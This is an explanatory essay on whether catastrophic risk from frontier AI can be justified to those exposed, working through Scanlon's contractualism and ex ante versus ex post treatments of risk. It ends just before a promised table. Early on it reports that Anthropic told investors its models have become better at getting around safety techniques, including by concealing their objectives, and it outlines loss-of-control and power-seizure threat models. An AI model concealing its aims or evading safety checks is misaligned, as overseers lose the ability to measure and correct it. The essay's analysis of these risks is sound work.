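# Can imposing catastrophic risk from frontier AI be justified to the people exposed?

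## What does it mean to justify a risk to the people exposed?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the more capable ones their developers are working towards. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some of these companies' leaders and staff think the technology carries a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of death or lasting loss of control for a large share of humanity, with extinction as the extreme case. If they are right, building it is a risk imposition, which is an act that exposes other people (in this case, everyone alive) to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm happens.

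Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the October 2026 prospectus for its first public sale of shares, and acknowledged that the concern exists within the company, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Evan Hubinger, one of its safety researchers, puts the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade above 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026).

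There are three main routes to such a catastrophe. First, developers could lose control of a misaligned system, one whose aims differ from those they meant to give it, and the system could then act on its aims at scale. Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline as a result. Second, people could misuse a system that works as intended, for example to develop biological or chemical weapons. Third, a government or small group could use AI to seize power and keep it. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes the company's worry that authoritarian rulers will turn the technology on their own citizens. A seizure of power can be a catastrophe even if it kills few people,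 since a lasting loss of control is enough.

A factory that endangers its neighbours can at least promise to compensate them if something goes wrong. Anthropic doubts that this would work for AI. Nolan reported that the company told investors the harm from a catastrophic incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. Compensation would also be impossible if AI caused human extinction, because nobody would be left to receive it.

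In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was leaving the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that no private company ought to be able to "impose this kind of risk on every living human", and that he supports efforts to make sure none ever can. Ideally, no single government or international project would be able to either, though he was less sure that this is feasible. He took the job anyway, partly because of what he expects other developers to do.

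His objection is about who creates the danger and who has to live with it, as well as how large it is. US securities law obliges a company to describe its risks to possible shareholders "so that people understand if they want to participate", as the market strategist Brian Mulberry told Ortutay. Someone who reads Anthropic's prospectus and dislikes it can decline to buy the shares, but cannot opt out of the danger. What could a developer tell that person, or anyone else exposed, that would justify it?

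### Scanlon's test

Philosopher T. M. Scanlon's 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other* bases a theory of right and wrong on questions of this kind. Under this theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if every principle allowing it could reasonably be rejected by someone. In the full formula, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* reproduces, people assess principles for regulating behaviour in general, as a basis for "informed, unforced, general agreement".

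Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, explains a principle as a claim that certain considerations are reason enough to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. A developer might propose the principle that a company may expose everyone to some chance of death when it expects large benefits and has taken the precautions it thinks adequate. Any company that meets these conditions could act on the principle, so someone deciding whether to reject it has to consider all the companies and systems it would permit over a lifetime, not just one release of one model. Scanlon allows burdens to add up in this way within a single life. He also counts the wish for security. People have reason to want justified confidence that others will not harm them, as well as reason to want to avoid the harm itself, so someone who is never harmed may still have lacked something that mattered.

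In Scanlon's theory, rejecting a principle is reasonable if one has sufficient reason to reject it after considering other people's reasons for wanting it. "Reasonable" requires only sufficient reason, just as a belief is reasonable when the available information gives one sufficient reason to hold it. The reasons for rejecting a principle must be personal, meaning that they concern how the objector's own life would go under it, so nobody can reject a principle on behalf of a nation or the sum of human happiness. Because no one can survey the preferences of eight billion people, Scanlon uses generic reasons, which are the reasons anyone in a given position would have.

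A complaint is one person's objection to an option on their own behalf, and it is as strong as what they stand to lose compared with an alternative. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, describes the natural way to compare complaints, which is to look for the largest. The person with the strongest complaint against an option can reasonably reject it if some alternative would leave nobody with so strong a complaint, but not if every alternative would burden someone else more heavily. The test therefore selects the option whose strongest complaint is weakest. Philosophers call this pairwise comparison because it compares only one person's complaint with one other person's.

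### Jones and the football viewers

Scanlon's Transmitter Room example shows what the procedure does. Jones, who works in the transmitter room of a television station, has had an accident and is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. His colleagues can save him only by interrupting the signal for about fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that millions of people are watching.

Suppose the shocks reduce Jones's welfare by 10,000 units and missing fifteen minutes of football reduces each viewer's by one. If there are more than 10,000 viewers, switching off the signal destroys more welfare than it saves. With fifty million viewers, it destroys five thousand times as much as it saves. Someone who wants to maximise total welfare must therefore leave Jones on the floor. In a pairwise comparison, the number of viewers is irrelevant. Jones's complaint has a strength of 10,000 and no viewer's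 is stronger than 1, so his colleagues should cut the broadcast. Most people think this is the right answer, and that it would still be right if the audience doubled.

When outcomes are uncertain, a welfare-maximiser maximises expected welfare, which is the sum of all gains and losses, each multiplied by its probability. Governments assess safety rules with cost-benefit analysis, a similar calculation in money. Analysts put a price on small risks of death by looking at how much money people accept to take them. If workers want an extra $900 a year for a job with an additional one-in-10,000 chance of death, the "value of a statistical life" is $9 million. At that price, a one-in-a-million chance of death for each of eight billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths, or $72 billion. (These figures are an illustration, not an estimate of the risk from AI.) A technology worth more than $72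 billion to its owners and customers would pass, even if most of the people it endangered received none of the money. An analyst can give extra weight to the losses of the poor, but still adds everyone's gains and losses together.

John Rawls objected that totals of this kind ignore the separateness of persons. A patient may sensibly accept a painful operation for the sake of healthy years afterwards, because the same person has both the pain and the years. Jones, however, gets nothing from the viewers' pleasure. Darwall explains in *Contractualism, Root and Branch* that contractualists do care about welfare, but because a loss of it gives someone grounds to reject a principle.

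Scanlon has since given up the strict one-against-one version because of rescue cases. Suppose five swimmers are on one rock and one is on another, the tide is rising, and a lifeguard has time to reach only one rock. Each of the six has the same complaint against drowning, so pairwise comparison ends in a tie, and the lifeguard might as well toss a coin. Scanlon now thinks that this fails to take everyone's reasons into account. The lone swimmer has to consider the reasons of all five others. One of those balances his own and four remain, so he cannot reasonably reject a principle that sends the boat to the five. An objection must still belong to a single person, but the number of people on each side can determine whether it is strong enough to reject a principle.

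Scanlon still thinks Jones should win, but for a different reason. A stranger's brief enjoyment is not relevant to the decision whether to relieve someone's agony, so there is nothing to add up. Both that enjoyment and the size of the audience become relevant when the company is choosing an hour for routine maintenance. Scanlon admits he has no general account of when a smaller reason is relevant to a larger one.

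Some of the benefits that AI developers promise are minor, like the fifteen minutes of football in Scanlon's example, and on both his earlier and present views no amount of them could justify a serious chance of killing someone. But people who will die without cures for their diseases have reasons of the same kind as the people whom AI endangers, and on Scanlon's present view such reasons can be added together against an objector's.

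### Agreed to, lawful, best overall

In Scanlon's contractualism, justification depends on what people have reason to accept or reject, not on what they actually agree to. A desperate person may agree to a danger that nobody could justify to them. Someone may also stubbornly refuse a trivial risk even when many lives depend on their taking it. Scanlon now somewhat regrets the name "contractualism" because it suggests that morality rests on a deal. Whether people exposed to risk from AI must also actually agree to it is a separate question.

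Legality is also separate from justification. A company that fully describes its risks in a prospectus has met its legal duty to disclose them to investors. That disclosure does not justify the risks to a farmer in Malawi who will never own the shares, and the law may not require the company to do so.

Being justifiable to each person also differs from being best overall. In Transmitter Room, leaving Jones on the floor might maximise welfare and still be wrong. A choice can also be justifiable without being best overall, as in a case of Derek Parfit's. Grey could give one of his organs to White, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years and lengthen White's by many more. The gift would be better overall, yet most people think that Grey may keep his organ. Parfit thought that Scanlon's theory implied the opposite, because White's loss is greater. Scanlon answers that a principle entitling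 White to the organ would also entitle the next person who needed it more to take it from White. Nobody could count on keeping anything, which weakens White's reason to want such a principle.

### The trouble with forbidding every risk

The rule that nobody may endanger other people without asking them is too strong to use against the developers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of Bob, who lives in a large city and benefits greatly from cars, both his own and other people's. One morning, while Bob is walking his dog, a driver kills him in an accident that is nobody's fault. As things turned out, Bob would have been better off if driving had been forbidden. His complaint about dying early is much stronger than the complaint of anyone who had to do without a car. If we compared complaints pairwise, based on what actually happened, we would therefore have to forbid driving.

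It would also forbid nearly everything else. If each person in a city of ten million has an independent one-in-a-million chance per year of dying as Bob did, about ten will die in an average year, and the chance of a year without a death is roughly 1 in 22,000. Any useful activity that carries some danger will almost certainly kill somebody in a large enough population.

Few contractualists accept the ban. Contractualists could instead limit their theory to harms that are certain and use utilitarianism for risks, but the theory would then apply to few real decisions, since most involve risk. Most contractualists look for a way to take into account Bob's position before the accident, when he had a great deal to gain from driving and only a tiny chance of dying from it.

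That does not help with Jeb, an Amish farmer who wants none of the benefits of modern life. He lives under a flight path on which no one consulted him, and debris from a passing aircraft kills him. Even before the accident, air travel exposed Jeb to a risk and gave him nothing he wanted in return. The best reply appeals to a broader principle, that people may pursue their own goals as they see fit. Jeb benefits from living in a society with that freedom because it also lets him farm as he does, and such a society has to tolerate some small risks. This reply is fairly convincing for falling debris, but less so for a technology that could end Jeb's way of life along with everyone else's, since it could also end the freedom that was supposed to make up for the risk.

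So someone who objects to the risk from AI has to explain how it differs from the risk from traffic. It isn't enough that a company imposes the risk without asking, because drivers and airlines do the same.

### Doubts about the test, and what other theories ask

Critics of contractualism often call it circular. If people may reject a principle because it permits wrongful acts, they must already know which acts are wrong, and they learn nothing new from the test. Contractualists reply that wrongness does not happen to a person in the way that pain or early death does, so it cannot serve as a personal reason for rejecting a principle. That answers the crude form of the objection, but Scanlon concedes that whether one reason is relevant to another is "broadly speaking a moral question", and to that extent the test relies on the moral judgement it was meant to explain. Someone who accepts this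 can still use the test to check that no individual's claim has been lost in adding up everyone's benefits and harms.

The strict version also has very odd implications. Parfit imagined a choice between one person suffering agony for a hundred years and a million people suffering it for a hundred years less a day. The one person has the strongest single complaint, so pairwise comparison requires sparing that person and letting the million suffer. Scanlon's newer version can avoid this, but only by specifying how greater and lesser harms trade off, and he knows of no satisfactory general account of that.

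Other objections concern who and what the theory leaves out. Suikkanen, in *Contractualism*, notes the charge that it gives implausible results for non-human animals and for people with limited cognitive abilities. Scanlon answers that his theory covers only what rational beings owe to one another, and that morality includes other things. That is a large concession when the risk is extinction, because many people think the end of humanity would be terrible for reasons beyond what it would do to any one victim, and no one could state those reasons as a personal complaint.

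A consequentialist judges acts by how good their results are. To decide whether to build frontier AI now, later or never, she would estimate the probability and value of each possible outcome and choose the option with the highest expected value. Who bears the risk matters to her only if it changes that expected value. This approach does not necessarily favor developers. If she counts the generations that extinction would prevent, a small chance of extinction may outweigh almost any benefit to people now alive. If she expects AI to bring enormous benefits for a very long time, she may accept a chance of death that few individuals would choose for themselves.

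A rights theorist would begin by asking whether each person exposed has a right against being killed or endangered in this way, and whether anyone has waived it. Benefits to other people do not normally cancel a right, just as White's extra years do not entitle him to Grey's organ. Scanlon finds this incomplete, because "he has a right" leaves open what a right is and why it should matter to someone who loses by it. Traffic is also a difficulty for rights theorists, because a right against every risk would prohibit driving, and a right only against risks above a certain size needs an argument for that size.

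On all three approaches, it would be wrong to build a dangerous system that benefits nobody. They differ over a system that raises expected welfare for humanity as a whole but gives some people, perhaps the young and healthy, worse prospects than they would have had without it. A consequentialist approves of building it unless another option would raise expected welfare more. A rights theorist asks whether those people consented. A contractualist must ask whether their complaint is stronger than that of the people who would lose by waiting, which requires deciding how to measure a complaint about a harm that may never happen.

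## Do people object to the chance of harm or to the harm itself?

Suppose a company releases a model that gives you a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, perhaps because someone will use it to make a virus. Contractualists disagree about what your complaint would be. On the ex ante view, it depends on your prospects when the company decides to release the model. You can complain about a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, and that complaint is about a thousandth as strong as a complaint about certain death. Philosophers call this reduction in strength discounting. On the ex post view, complaints depend on the harms in the possible outcomes, whoever turns out to suffer them. If you die, your complaint is about dying, and the low chance of death beforehand does not weaken it.

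A developer will obviously find it easier to justify small chances of death than deaths.

### Three vaccines

*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) compares the two views using a case called Mass Vaccination. A virus will kill one million young children unless we vaccinate them, and we can produce only one kind of vaccine.

- Vaccine 1 saves every child's life, but the virus will permanently paralyse one of each child's legs.
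- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying because the vaccine does nothing. The outcomes for different children are independent.
- Vaccine 3 protects 999,000 children completely, but it cannot work for the other 1,000 because of their genes. We know who they are.

We should expect about a thousand deaths with either Vaccine 2 or Vaccine 3. Frick calls the children who die after receiving Vaccine 2 "luckless" and the thousand whom Vaccine 3 cannot help "doomed".

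Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, suggests a scale on which life in full health is worth 10 to a child, life with one paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Weighting these values by their probabilities gives each child an expected utility of 8 with Vaccine 1 and 9.99 with Vaccine 2. If we measure complaints by what a child loses compared with the other vaccine, the strongest are as follows.

| Choice | Strongest complaints ex ante | Ex ante choice | Strongest complaints ex post | Ex post choice |
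|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 or 2 | 1.99 against Vaccine 1, none against Vaccine 2 | Vaccine 2 | 2 against Vaccine 1, 8 against Vaccine 2 | Vaccine 1 |
| Vaccine 1 or 3 | 2 against Vaccine 1, 8 against Vaccine 3 | Vaccine 1 | 2 against Vaccine 1, 8 against Vaccine 3 | Vaccine 1 |
| Vaccine 2 or 3 | 0.01 against Vaccine 2, 9.99 against Vaccine 3 | Vaccine 2 | 10 against each | Either |

The ex ante and ex post views disagree about Vaccine 2. Before anyone receives a dose, it offers every child better prospects than Vaccine 1, so no child has an ex ante complaint against it. Afterwards, a child who has died is worse off by 8 than if they had received Vaccine 1 and lived with a paralysed leg. Nobody who receives Vaccine 1 loses more than 2. The ex post view therefore favours Vaccine 1, even though the virus would then leave a million children with a paralysed leg.

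Most people would choose Vaccine 2. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, points out that we think it acceptable to immunise children against serious but non-fatal diseases even when we know the vaccine could kill a few of them. Frick also faults the ex post view for treating the unlucky and the doomed alike. Every child had an excellent chance with Vaccine 2, but the doomed children never had any chance with Vaccine 3.

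### One child at a time

Frick's main argument for the ex ante view begins with a case in which Ann is the only child with the virus. Nobody else gains or loses from the choice, so we should do whatever is best for her. On Rüger's figures that is Vaccine 2, by 9.99 to 8. If she is unlucky and dies, we still made the right choice, and she has no complaint.

If we add a second child in exactly the same position, Vaccine 2 is best for that child for the same reason that it is best for Ann. The extra dose costs nothing, and whether the vaccine works for one child has no effect on the other. However many children we add in this way, giving Vaccine 2 to one never makes things worse for another. With a million children, some will almost certainly die, but we will only have repeated a choice that was right for each child. We can tell every family that we did what was best for their child when we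 had to choose, which we could not say if we had chosen Vaccine 1.

This reasoning leads to the ex ante Pareto principle, under which we should choose an option if it gives every person better prospects than any alternative does.

Frick thinks ex post contractualists cannot explain where the argument goes wrong. If Ann has no complaint when she alone takes Vaccine 2 and dies, it is odd for her to have one because other children took it too. Vaccinating the other children made it almost certain that somebody would die, but it did not change Ann's own chances.

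Ann should prefer Vaccine 2 as long as life with a paralysed leg is worth less than 9.99, so the conclusion does not depend on the exact value. But the same reasoning could justify much more dangerous vaccines. If life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, a vaccine with a 19% chance of failure would still be better for Ann than Vaccine 1, by 8.1 to 8. If we gave it to a million children, about 190,000 would die. Parents who would refuse that gamble for their own child should conclude that life with a paralysed leg is worth more than 8. An argument that frontier AI is a good gamble for each person would depend just as much on the value it assigned to life without frontier AI.

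### Victims nobody can name

Suikkanen discusses a case from Sophia Reibetanz Moreau. A war has just ended, and one unexploded mine remains in a field that a hundred labourers are about to till. One of them is certain to hit it. Only you can operate the mine detector, but you will catch pneumonia if you go out in this weather. The labourer's injury would be ten times as bad as your illness. On the ex ante view, each labourer has only a 1% chance of the injury, so each has a complaint a tenth as strong as yours, and you may stay inside. Reibetanz Moreau thinks this is a mistake. We know that someone will be injured, and she does not see why our not knowing who it will be should weaken that person's complaint.

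Rüger makes the same objection to Frick. In his version of Vaccine 3, we have tested all the children and found exactly 1,000 whom the vaccine cannot help, but we have then lost the records. As far as anyone can tell, each child now has a 0.1% chance of being one of the 1,000. The children's prospects are therefore the same as with Vaccine 2, so the ex ante view permits a vaccine that it forbade when we had the records.

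Rüger then supposes that there are two vaccines of this kind, each of which would fail a different, unknown thousand children. We have no reason to prefer either, so we pick one at random. Before we use it, we learn from recovered records the names of the thousand children it would fail. Frick's view implies that we should switch to the other vaccine, whose victims are still anonymous. Rüger thinks that switching would be a pointless second lottery, favouring one group of a thousand children over another for no reason. Frick discusses a case in which a test could identify the doomed children but would be very expensive. He thinks we may go ahead without the test, because there are limits to what anyone can expect us to spend on finding out about their particular case.

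The glass box cases apply the objection to the ex ante Pareto principle. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes and makes you choose where he shoots. One box has ordinary glass, and a bullet would kill the person inside. The other 25 have heavier glass that would stop the bullets, but the splinters would disfigure all 25 occupants for life and reduce their welfare from 10 to 9.5. If you refuse to choose, he will kill everyone.

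Suppose the boxes are clear, and you can see a woman called Zeta in the weak one. Contractualists should save her, because she would lose 10 and nobody else would lose more than 0.5. Now suppose the boxes are opaque, and neither you nor the hostages know who is in the weak one. Each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of being there. If the villain shoots at the weak box, each hostage's expected utility is 9.62, and if he shoots at the other 25 it is 9.52. Everyone has better prospects if he shoots at the weak box, so under the ex ante Pareto principle you should let the person inside die.

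Rüger finds no reason why it should matter whether the glass is opaque. He also objects that the answer depends on the number of hostages. With only 19 heavy boxes, each hostage's prospects would be better if the person in the weak box lived. Adding six more people with the same scars would reverse the decision, though nobody's injury would be any worse. This looks much like adding up the football viewers' enjoyment against Jones's pain. Frick replies that he counts the numbers only because they affect each individual's prospects. All 26 hostages, if asked, would want the villain to shoot at the weak box, and Rüger's view requires overruling them.

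Frick does think that it matters whether we can identify a victim. In another of his cases, a miner named Gareth is trapped underground and will die unless we spend all our money on rescuing him. We could instead spend it on making the mine safer, which would cut each of 100 other miners' risk of death from 3% to 1%. Gareth is an identified victim. The two miners we would expect to save are statistical victims, since we cannot know in advance who they would be. On the ex ante view we should rescue Gareth, because he has a far stronger complaint about being left to certain death than any other miner has about missing a two-point reduction in risk.

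This is attractive when there are 100 other miners. But the comparison is the same if there are a million and rescuing Gareth means about 20,000 extra deaths. Frick concedes that we should then let Gareth die. He argues that contractualism is only one part of the morality of how we treat each other, and that the effect on people's overall welfare is sometimes more important. Rüger answers that ex post contractualists could appeal to welfare in the same way whenever their own view gave an unwelcome answer, for instance to justify choosing Vaccine 2.

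The ex ante view also seems to allow some cruel policies. Suppose a government chooses a few people by lottery and performs painful, dangerous medical experiments on them against their will. If the research is valuable enough, the policy might improve everyone's prospects before the draw. Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante view for this reason. Frick responds with his "decomposition test", which requires every stage of a policy to be justifiable to each person when it happens. The lottery fails this test because, after the draw, nobody can justify the experiments to the people chosen.

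A pair of cases from Frances Kamm, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supports something like this test. Many people think that a city may let its ambulances speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. Far fewer think that the city may forbid an ambulance driver to brake for a pedestrian she can see, even if braking would cause a delay that kills the five patients in the back. If Frick's test is right, an AI developer has to justify its plan at the start and, if it later learns that a particular group of people will suffer, be able to justify to them its decision to continue.

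### Bridges and aeroplanes

The ex post view has trouble permitting ordinary activities that carry risk, as the case of Bob and the car showed. Elizabeth Ashford made the same objection using aviation, and Fried makes it using bridges in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* If everyone could "peek ahead" before deciding whether to reject a principle that allows bridges, somebody would find that they die during construction, and their death would matter more than anyone else's shorter drive to work.

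Fried does not think the ex ante view solves the problem. If people know only their prospects, and those prospects are much the same for everyone, each person will favour whatever is best on average, which is usually what a utilitarian would choose. She concludes that the ex post view "proves too much" and the ex ante view "proves too little", because it hardly limits the adding up of benefits and harms that contractualists set out to avoid. In the opaque boxes case, for example, if everyone has equal chances, shooting at the weak box gives the hostages better prospects when there are more than twenty heavy boxes, which is exactly when a utilitarian would do so.

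Scanlon originally argued that people may carry on a risky activity if they take reasonable precautions, because a principle that demanded more would restrict everyone's life too severely. Most of us think about driving this way. But Bob's complaint is still the strongest even though the driver who killed him was not at fault, so an ex post contractualist who compares individual complaints one against one has not yet explained why reasonable precautions are enough.

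Another defence is that a ban would also cause deaths. If nobody could drive or fly, some patients would not reach a hospital in time, and their complaints would be as strong as those of the people who die in accidents. This is a good argument for allowing ambulances, and perhaps transport in general, but a poor one for allowing fireworks.

Waisman (2014), in *Reasonable Precaution for the Individual*, tries to say how much precaution is reasonable without adding up costs across people. In one example, a city of five million is building a bridge, and safety nets would cut the risk of death for each of the 2,000 construction workers from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. The nets cost $10 million and would be expected to save one life, so a cost-benefit analyst who values a life at $5 million will leave them out. Waisman instead compares the $2 each resident would pay with the $2,500 the lower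 risk is worth to each worker, and concludes that the city should buy the nets.

Waisman's full rule is to keep spending on safety until more of it would burden each person who pays more than it would help each person at risk, or would threaten the activity's survival, whichever comes first. This rule is more protective than cost-benefit analysis when a large group pays to protect a small one. However, he values the nets by the reduction in each worker's risk, an ex ante measure. His rule also assumes that the activity should continue, so it could require an AI developer to spend far more on safety, but never to stop. Endörfer argues in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that both the ex ante and ex post views can also require compensation for victims.

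Scanlon changed his mind about when to discount a harm by its probability. In *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska*, Scanlon (2013) argues that we should sometimes consider a risk of harm ex ante, and Rüger notes that Scanlon credited an early version of Frick's paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contractualists now hold either an ex ante view or a mixture of ex ante and ex post views.

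Scanlon has more recently accepted that numbers can count, which may give ex post contractualists another way to deal with the vaccines. Choosing Vaccine 1 would mean about a thousand paralysed legs for every life saved. Scanlon allows that enough cases of one serious injury might counterbalance a death, though we would have to decide how many. If a thousand paralysed legs are enough, the children who would die under Vaccine 2 cannot reasonably reject it, even if we do not discount their complaints at all. Fried remains unconvinced by the move to the ex ante view. In *Can Contractualism Be Saved?*, she accepts that it removes the paradox of making an act's wrongness depend on its consequences, but argues that its own problems confine it to a few stylised cases.

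### Dust, Wheel and Guns

Part of the disagreement is about what it means to have a prospect. Steuwer examines this using three cases from Michael Otsuka. A comet carrying a deadly pathogen is heading for the United States and will kill millions unless the government acts. One way to stop it would release a hazard over Florida, and a man called Bob Johnson would lose his leg. The alternative would put the forty million residents of California at risk.

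In Dust, saving Johnson's leg would create a dust cloud over California that will kill exactly one person, who has a genetic predisposition to react to it. Nobody knows who this is, so as far as anyone can tell, each Californian has a one-in-forty-million chance of dying. If we discount each Californian's complaint by that chance, none is nearly as strong as Johnson's, and the government should let the Californian die to save Johnson's leg. Steuwer, like Otsuka, thinks this is clearly wrong. The Californian with the predisposition is already a definite person, and the dust is certain to kill them.

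In the case called Wheel, a giant roulette wheel in the sky replaces the dust. It will drop a ball that kills exactly one Californian, and because the process is truly random, nothing before the spin determines who will die. Otsuka would still sacrifice Johnson's leg, because one Californian is certain to die. Steuwer would not, because no one faces more than a one-in-forty-million chance of death before the wheel spins. "The Californian whom the ball will hit" refers to different people in different outcomes, whereas "the Californian with the predisposition" refers to the same person in every outcome.

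In Guns, a separate gun points at each Californian, and each gun has an independent one-in-forty-million chance of firing. Each person's risk is the same as in Wheel, and the expected number of deaths is still one, but the actual number could be anything from zero to forty million. There is a 63% chance that at least one person will die, a 26% chance that at least two will, and an 8% chance that at least three will.

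Reibetanz Moreau argues that an ex post contractualist should consider a future victim's complaint only if we know that there will be a victim, which we do in Wheel but not in Guns. Steuwer objects that this makes too much depend on remote possibilities. Suppose we toss a coin that will harm one person if it lands heads and another if it lands tails. Someone seems certain to suffer, but the coin could land on its edge and harm no one, so we don't know that there will be a victim. It would be strange if that possibility changed whether we may toss the coin.

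Steuwer proposes a better rule for the ex post view. In each possible outcome of Guns, rank the Californians from worst off to best off. Whoever comes first has a complaint against death, which we discount by 37%, the chance that nobody will die. We discount the complaint of whoever comes second by 74%, the third by 92%, and so on down to the forty-millionth. On Rüger's scale, the top three complaints have strengths of about 6.3, 2.6 and 0.8. If Johnson's complaint against losing a leg has a strength of 2, the worst-off Californian still has a stronger complaint, so the government should choose Florida.

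This makes the ex post view usable when harm is uncertain, but Steuwer thinks the view still fails. One of his objections concerns risks that would strike everyone at once, and another is that the rule makes population size matter too much. Suppose polluted groundwater will make every Californian lose a little finger unless the authorities treat it with a chemical, and the chemical has an independent one-in-forty-million chance of killing each resident. If the state government decides, there is a 63% chance that at least one person will die, and the worst-off resident's complaint, even discounted by that chance, is much stronger than a complaint about losing a finger. If Santa Barbara County decides for its 450,000 residents, the chance of a death is only slightly over 1%, and the discounted complaint may be weaker than one about losing a finger. Under this rule, it could therefore be right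 for every county to use the chemical but wrong for the state to use it, even though each resident's prospects would be the same. A developer could exploit this by releasing a dangerous system one town at a time.

An ex post contractualist might answer that the test applies to principles, and that a principle allowing one county to use the chemical allows every county to use it. That would prevent the trick. But among all the people a principle could ever affect, someone will almost certainly die, so the discount almost disappears and Fried's objection that nobody could build a bridge applies again.

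### The luckless and the doomed

Steuwer calls his position objective ex ante contractualism. It measures a person's prospects by objective chances, meaning how likely the harm is given the facts about that person, whether or not we know those facts. The figure of one in forty million is an objective chance in Wheel and Guns, but in Dust it reflects only our ignorance, because the victim's objective chance of death is 100% and everyone else's is zero.

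He illustrates this by imagining the president apologising to the victim before she acts. In Dust she can address the Californian with the predisposition, who is a real person even if she does not know the name. In Wheel she can only address whoever the ball turns out to hit, who is not yet anyone in particular. If she chooses Florida for that person's sake, nobody will ever be able to tell Johnson who he lost his leg for.

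Steuwer also thinks that being doomed is worse than being unlucky. He cites a story about an Allied air base in the South Pacific, which Anatol Rapoport told but could not vouch for. Only one pilot in four was surviving his allotted missions. Under an alternative plan, half the pilots would have flown one-way missions, with more bombs and too little fuel to return, while the rest stayed home. This would have doubled the survival rate to one in two, but the plan was rejected. Steuwer takes this as evidence that people have a special objection to sending someone to certain death. Before a random draw, though, the plan would have given every pilot better odds. Steuwer therefore relies on Frick's decomposition test, because after the draw the commanders would have had to order particular men to die.

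Steuwer's position agrees with Rüger about the lost records, because the same children are doomed whether or not we have the list. But it also has odd consequences. Suppose a vaccine kills one person in four million. If the deaths come from random mutations, they count as bad luck and the vaccine may be permissible. If they come from an undetectable gene, the victims have full-strength complaints, even though the number of deaths is the same and no doctor could tell the difference beforehand. Steuwer accepts this, and he also accepts that if the roulette wheel dropped ten balls instead of one, the government could let ten Californians die to save Johnson's leg. Each would have faced a one-in-four-million risk, and we would expect any of them to take that risk if Johnson needed an ambulance. But he allows that with enough deaths we should depart from contractualism, just as people who believe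 in rights usually allow exceptions to prevent a catastrophe.

Rüger doubts that objective chances exist and thinks a moral theory is less attractive if it needs them. If the laws of physics already determine everything that will happen, every victim was always going to be harmed. Steuwer answers that chance depends on the level at which we describe the world. Even if the position of every particle settles who will die on the roads next year, the history of people and cars does not, and people and cars are what we make decisions about. On this account, traffic deaths are a matter of chance, so Steuwer's view can permit driving.

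### Adding the risk to the harm

Suikkanen tries to combine the two views. He keeps the ex post perspective and does not discount any harm, but he adds a second kind of complaint, about having to live with a risk. If someone plays Russian roulette with you, you can complain about the risk even if the gun doesn't fire. If it does fire, you can object to both the injury and the risk. Scanlon already allows one person's objections to a principle to add up, so Suikkanen adds these two together.

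In Mass Vaccination, a child who dies after receiving Vaccine 2 can object to the death and to having faced a 0.1% chance of it. A child who receives Vaccine 1 can object to the paralysed leg and to having faced a 100% chance of paralysis. Suikkanen argues that if we give enough weight to complaints about risk, the child with the paralysed leg has the stronger combined complaint, and we should choose Vaccine 2. Counting both complaints also lets him treat a doomed child's complaint as stronger than a luckless child's, because the doomed child faced a greater risk.

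The weight given to risk has to be surprisingly large. Suppose we measure each loss from full health on Rüger's scale, where death is a loss of 10 and a paralysed leg is a loss of 2, and that complaints about risk are proportional to the expected loss. Vaccine 2 is then the better choice only if a risk counts for more than four times its expected loss. A child would have to object four times as strongly to having been certain to lose the use of a leg as to losing it. That seems to count the same injury five times rather than add a second complaint.

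Suikkanen handles the miners in a similar way. When there are 100 other miners, Gareth can complain about his death and about the broken assurance that others would help him, which is enough to decide the matter in his favour. When there are a million, a miner who later dies can complain about the death and about the serious risk of working under a policy that always put rescue before prevention. Suikkanen thinks these together outweigh Gareth's complaint.

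Suikkanen says that whatever the right answers are in cases like these, some version of his theory will match them, because we can adjust how much risks count. He regards this as an advantage, but it also means that we cannot use the theory to find the right answers unless we already know them. Rüger criticised Frick's appeal to overall welfare for leaving too many free parameters, and the same criticism applies here.

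Contractualists still disagree about how much weight to give a risk as such, whether someone we can describe only by their future fate can have a complaint, and whether it matters that a victim's fate is already settled. The last question is particularly difficult for AI. A terrorist who might misuse a model may not yet have decided to, so his future victims are more like the people under the roulette wheel. But a misaligned model's aims may already be fixed when a company releases it, even though nobody knows what they are. If those aims are dangerous enough, the fate of the people it will harm is already settled. We can't judge the strength of their complaint from Dust, because the government in that case knows that someone will die, and the company does not.

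## What changes when everyone would be harmed together?

Extinction would kill everyone, whereas vaccines, mines and roulette wheels leave some people dead and others unharmed. Suppose a company releases a system that has a 5% chance of killing everyone and will otherwise kill no one. On the ex ante view, each person's complaint is a twentieth as strong as a complaint about certain death. On the ex post view, we can use Steuwer's rule, which ranks people from worst off to best off. The person in each place has a 5% chance of dying, because everyone lives or dies together, so each complaint is again a twentieth as strong as one about certain death. The two views give the same result, whatever the probability.

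Philosophers call a risk correlated if it harms either everyone exposed or no one. Steuwer adds an example to the cases about the comet and Bob Johnson's leg. In Gas, the government can save Bob's leg by releasing a gas over California that has a one-in-forty-million chance of turning toxic and killing all forty million residents. Each resident's risk is the same as under the roulette wheel, and the expected number of deaths is still one. The ex post view forbids the wheel because someone is certain to die, but it permits the gas because no resident can complain of more than a one-in-forty-million chance of death.

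The table applies Steuwer's ranking rule to three invented dangers in a population of eight billion. The figures are not his, and they are not estimates of the risk from AI. The strength of each complaint is given as a percentage of the strength of a complaint about certain death.

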